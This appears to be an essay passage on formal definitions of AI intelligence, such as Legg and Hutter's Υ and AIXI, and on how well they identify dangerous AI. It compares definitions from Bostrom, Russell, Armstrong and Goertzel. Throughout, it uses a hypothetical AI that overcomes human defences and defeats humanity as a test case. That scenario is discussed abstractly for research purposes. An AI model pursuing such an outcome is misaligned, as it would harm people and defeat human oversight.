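The opening post in *How to measure optimisation power* was about a measure that would identify an AI to fear. It objected to counting bits because an AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human one but only slightly better. As a reply explained, if half of all possible solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. Another commenter thought people probably care more about optimisation power than about intelligence.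 In a different forum thread, a user tired of arguments about the word "intelligence" suggested saying "scary AI" instead, and agreeing that scary AI is scary by definition. This would at least stop anyone from treating a low intelligence score as proof of safety.

### The agent with the highest Υ may be harmless

Conversely, Υ can give its top rank to an agent that can do nothing in the actual universe. AIXI is the obvious example, since nobody can build it. One forum user complained that researchers who define intelligence this way end up saying they have developed "the maximally intelligent being, but it's completely useless". The user argued that if intelligence is useful and a maximally intelligent being is useless, there must be a mistake somewhere.

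Another user replied that universality was a merit of the definition and asked for evidence that Legg and Hutter had ever called AIXI useless. The first user had none and made a narrower complaint, that AIXI is uncomputable and that they knew of no program based on it that solved a real problem better than existing methods. The other user answered that AIXI is openly presented as an abstract model, but agreed that some claims about its computable variant, AIXI-tl, seemed inaccurate.

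The complaint conflates two kinds of uselessness. Something can be useless because it can't exist, but this doesn't count against a definition. Physicists can calculate the highest efficiency that any heat engine could reach between two given temperatures, and engineers find this limit helpful although no real engine reaches it. AIXI is a less helpful limit in one respect. No engine can beat the physicists' limit, but AIXI's score is a limit only on average across environments, so an agent with enough built-in knowledge can beat it in our world.

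An agent can also be useless here although someone could build it. Some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of the total weight in Υ, and with a simple reference machine our world could well fall outside it. Suppose an agent does as well as AIXI in every environment in that set and does nothing in all the others. Its Υ is within 0.01 of the maximum, but in our world it would sit still. A single vacuum cleaner would be of more use, and a determined child could defeat it. (No computable agent may be able to match AIXI over the whole set, but the problem would remain for one that came fairly close.)

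This case is more damaging to Υ than AIXI's uncomputability. It is the reverse of the case of the AI that overcomes all human defences, and it shows that Υ can rate a harmless agent highly as well as miss a dangerous one. It is odd to rank an agent that can't begin to cope with any world as rich as ours above all the people who can. A defender might reply that the idle agent is very intelligent and merely out of place, like a brilliant mathematician lost in a jungle, but the mathematician would learn something about the jungle.

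Armstrong uses a perfect but impossible agent in a way that avoids these difficulties. He imagines asking an AIXI-like "super-agent" to design an AI that could exist in our world and would serve the super-agent's goals as effectively as possible. The super-agent can be impossible because the thought experiment is only meant to show that the AI it designs is possible. The super-agent is the best across all the environments it might face, but only the AI it designs, which is the best for our world, could threaten anyone.

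### Definitions in writing on AI risk

Writers who worry about dangerous AI have mostly avoided the extremes of averaging an agent's performance over all computable environments and counting only what it actually achieves.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The phrase "of interest" determines which domains count, roughly as 2^(-K) determines how much each environment counts in Υ. But it selects domains by their importance to people rather than by program length, and it leaves the exact choice open.

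Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Of these definitions, his comes closest to V(π,μ*), the expected outcome in the actual environment. It therefore tends to overrate the billionaire of average ability, whose actions can also be expected to succeed. Russell separately calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. An AI that defeats humanity could therefore be highly intelligent by his definition and still be disastrous for our objectives.

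Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, favoured Yudkowsky's cross-domain optimisation as a working definition of intelligence. Ben Goertzel, with whom he discussed the subject in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, prefers "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Goertzel said that the goal doesn't matter as long as it is complex and the system achieves it. Turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would qualify, although he felt that in another sense this was a stupid goal. His wording reverses Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments. Other writers on AI risk have used Legg and Hutter's informal definition without the mathematics. One draft paper that forum users discussed endorsed the informal definition but explicitly not Legg's formula.

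Armstrong looks for the ability to achieve goals in "varied and general situations". He defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average human, and suggests limiting these to tasks people can do over the internet, so that robot bodies don't matter. For example, the AI would have to write ironic limericks and find the best deal on Halloween costumes. A superhuman AI would have to surpass the best human at all or almost all tasks.

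Like Yudkowsky, Armstrong uses different starting positions to decide whether an agent has a goal. If the agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is probably one of its goals. By this test, an asteroid has no goal.

The threat argument also challenges some of these definitions. An AI might defeat humanity through excellent planning and knowledge of computers, yet write bad novels and limericks. It would fall short of Armstrong's superhuman AI, and perhaps of Bostrom's superintelligence. Most people would conclude that an AI can be dangerous before it meets these definitions, not that the definitions are wrong. A supporter of Υ can say the same.

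Evaluators of dangerous AI systems also use situations close to our own. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models in realistic simulations. A success rate over such simulations is an ensemble measure that puts all its weight on situations resembling real ones. If an AI system does harm outside a test, the harm is an actual outcome, but evaluators can't learn from it alone what the system would do under different safeguards.

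### How much our world has to count

Suppose an evaluator accepts that the AI which outplans humanity must rank above some rival that is better in strange worlds. This sets a minimum for the weight of worlds like ours. Let W be their share of the total weight. If the AI's average lead over the rival is d in those worlds, and the rival's average lead is e in all the others, the AI ranks higher when:

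W > e ÷ (d + e)

Agent B leads agent A by 0.9 in the third environment and trails by 0.4 in the other two, so B ranks higher only if the third environment has more than about 31% of the total weight. If B did as badly as possible in the other two and A did as well as possible, e would be 1 and the minimum would rise to about 53%. Giving worlds like ours just over that weight is therefore enough for an AI with a lead of 0.9 in them to rank higher, "however badly it would do in other universes". The remaining 47% could still go to worlds that are nothing like ours. The minimum approaches 100% only when the AI's lead in worlds like ours is close to zero, and then it is no longer obvious that the AI is more intelligent than its rival.

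The evaluator also has to decide how to divide the weight among the worlds like ours. In the example of the ten defences, compare the AI that would overcome nine of them with a program whose one fixed plan of attack happens to work only against the defence people actually use. If success scores 1 and failure 0, both score 1 when all the weight is on the actual world. When the weight is spread evenly over the ten defences, the AI scores 0.9 and the program 0.1. An evaluator who removes every counterfactual therefore ignores the difference that made the AI seem intelligent. The weight has to cover worlds in which people respond differently, and probably also some in which the AI starts with fewer resources or has another goal.

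It is less clear whether worlds with different laws of nature deserve any weight. On a mailing list about AIXI in October 2011, one participant called universes with other laws "metaphysical fantasies" and suggested using our universe as the reference machine, with program length measured on the most basic computer that physics allows. Another answered that restricting a theory to physically possible worlds would be hard because nobody fully knows the laws of physics, whereas we know which worlds a program can describe.

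Present-day physics is probably accurate enough to assess most threats, since a struggle between people and an AI would involve computers, factories and electricity. But an AI that was far better at science than people might discover and use a physical law unknown to them. Evaluators who tested it only in worlds that follow present-day physics could then underestimate what it would do in the real one.
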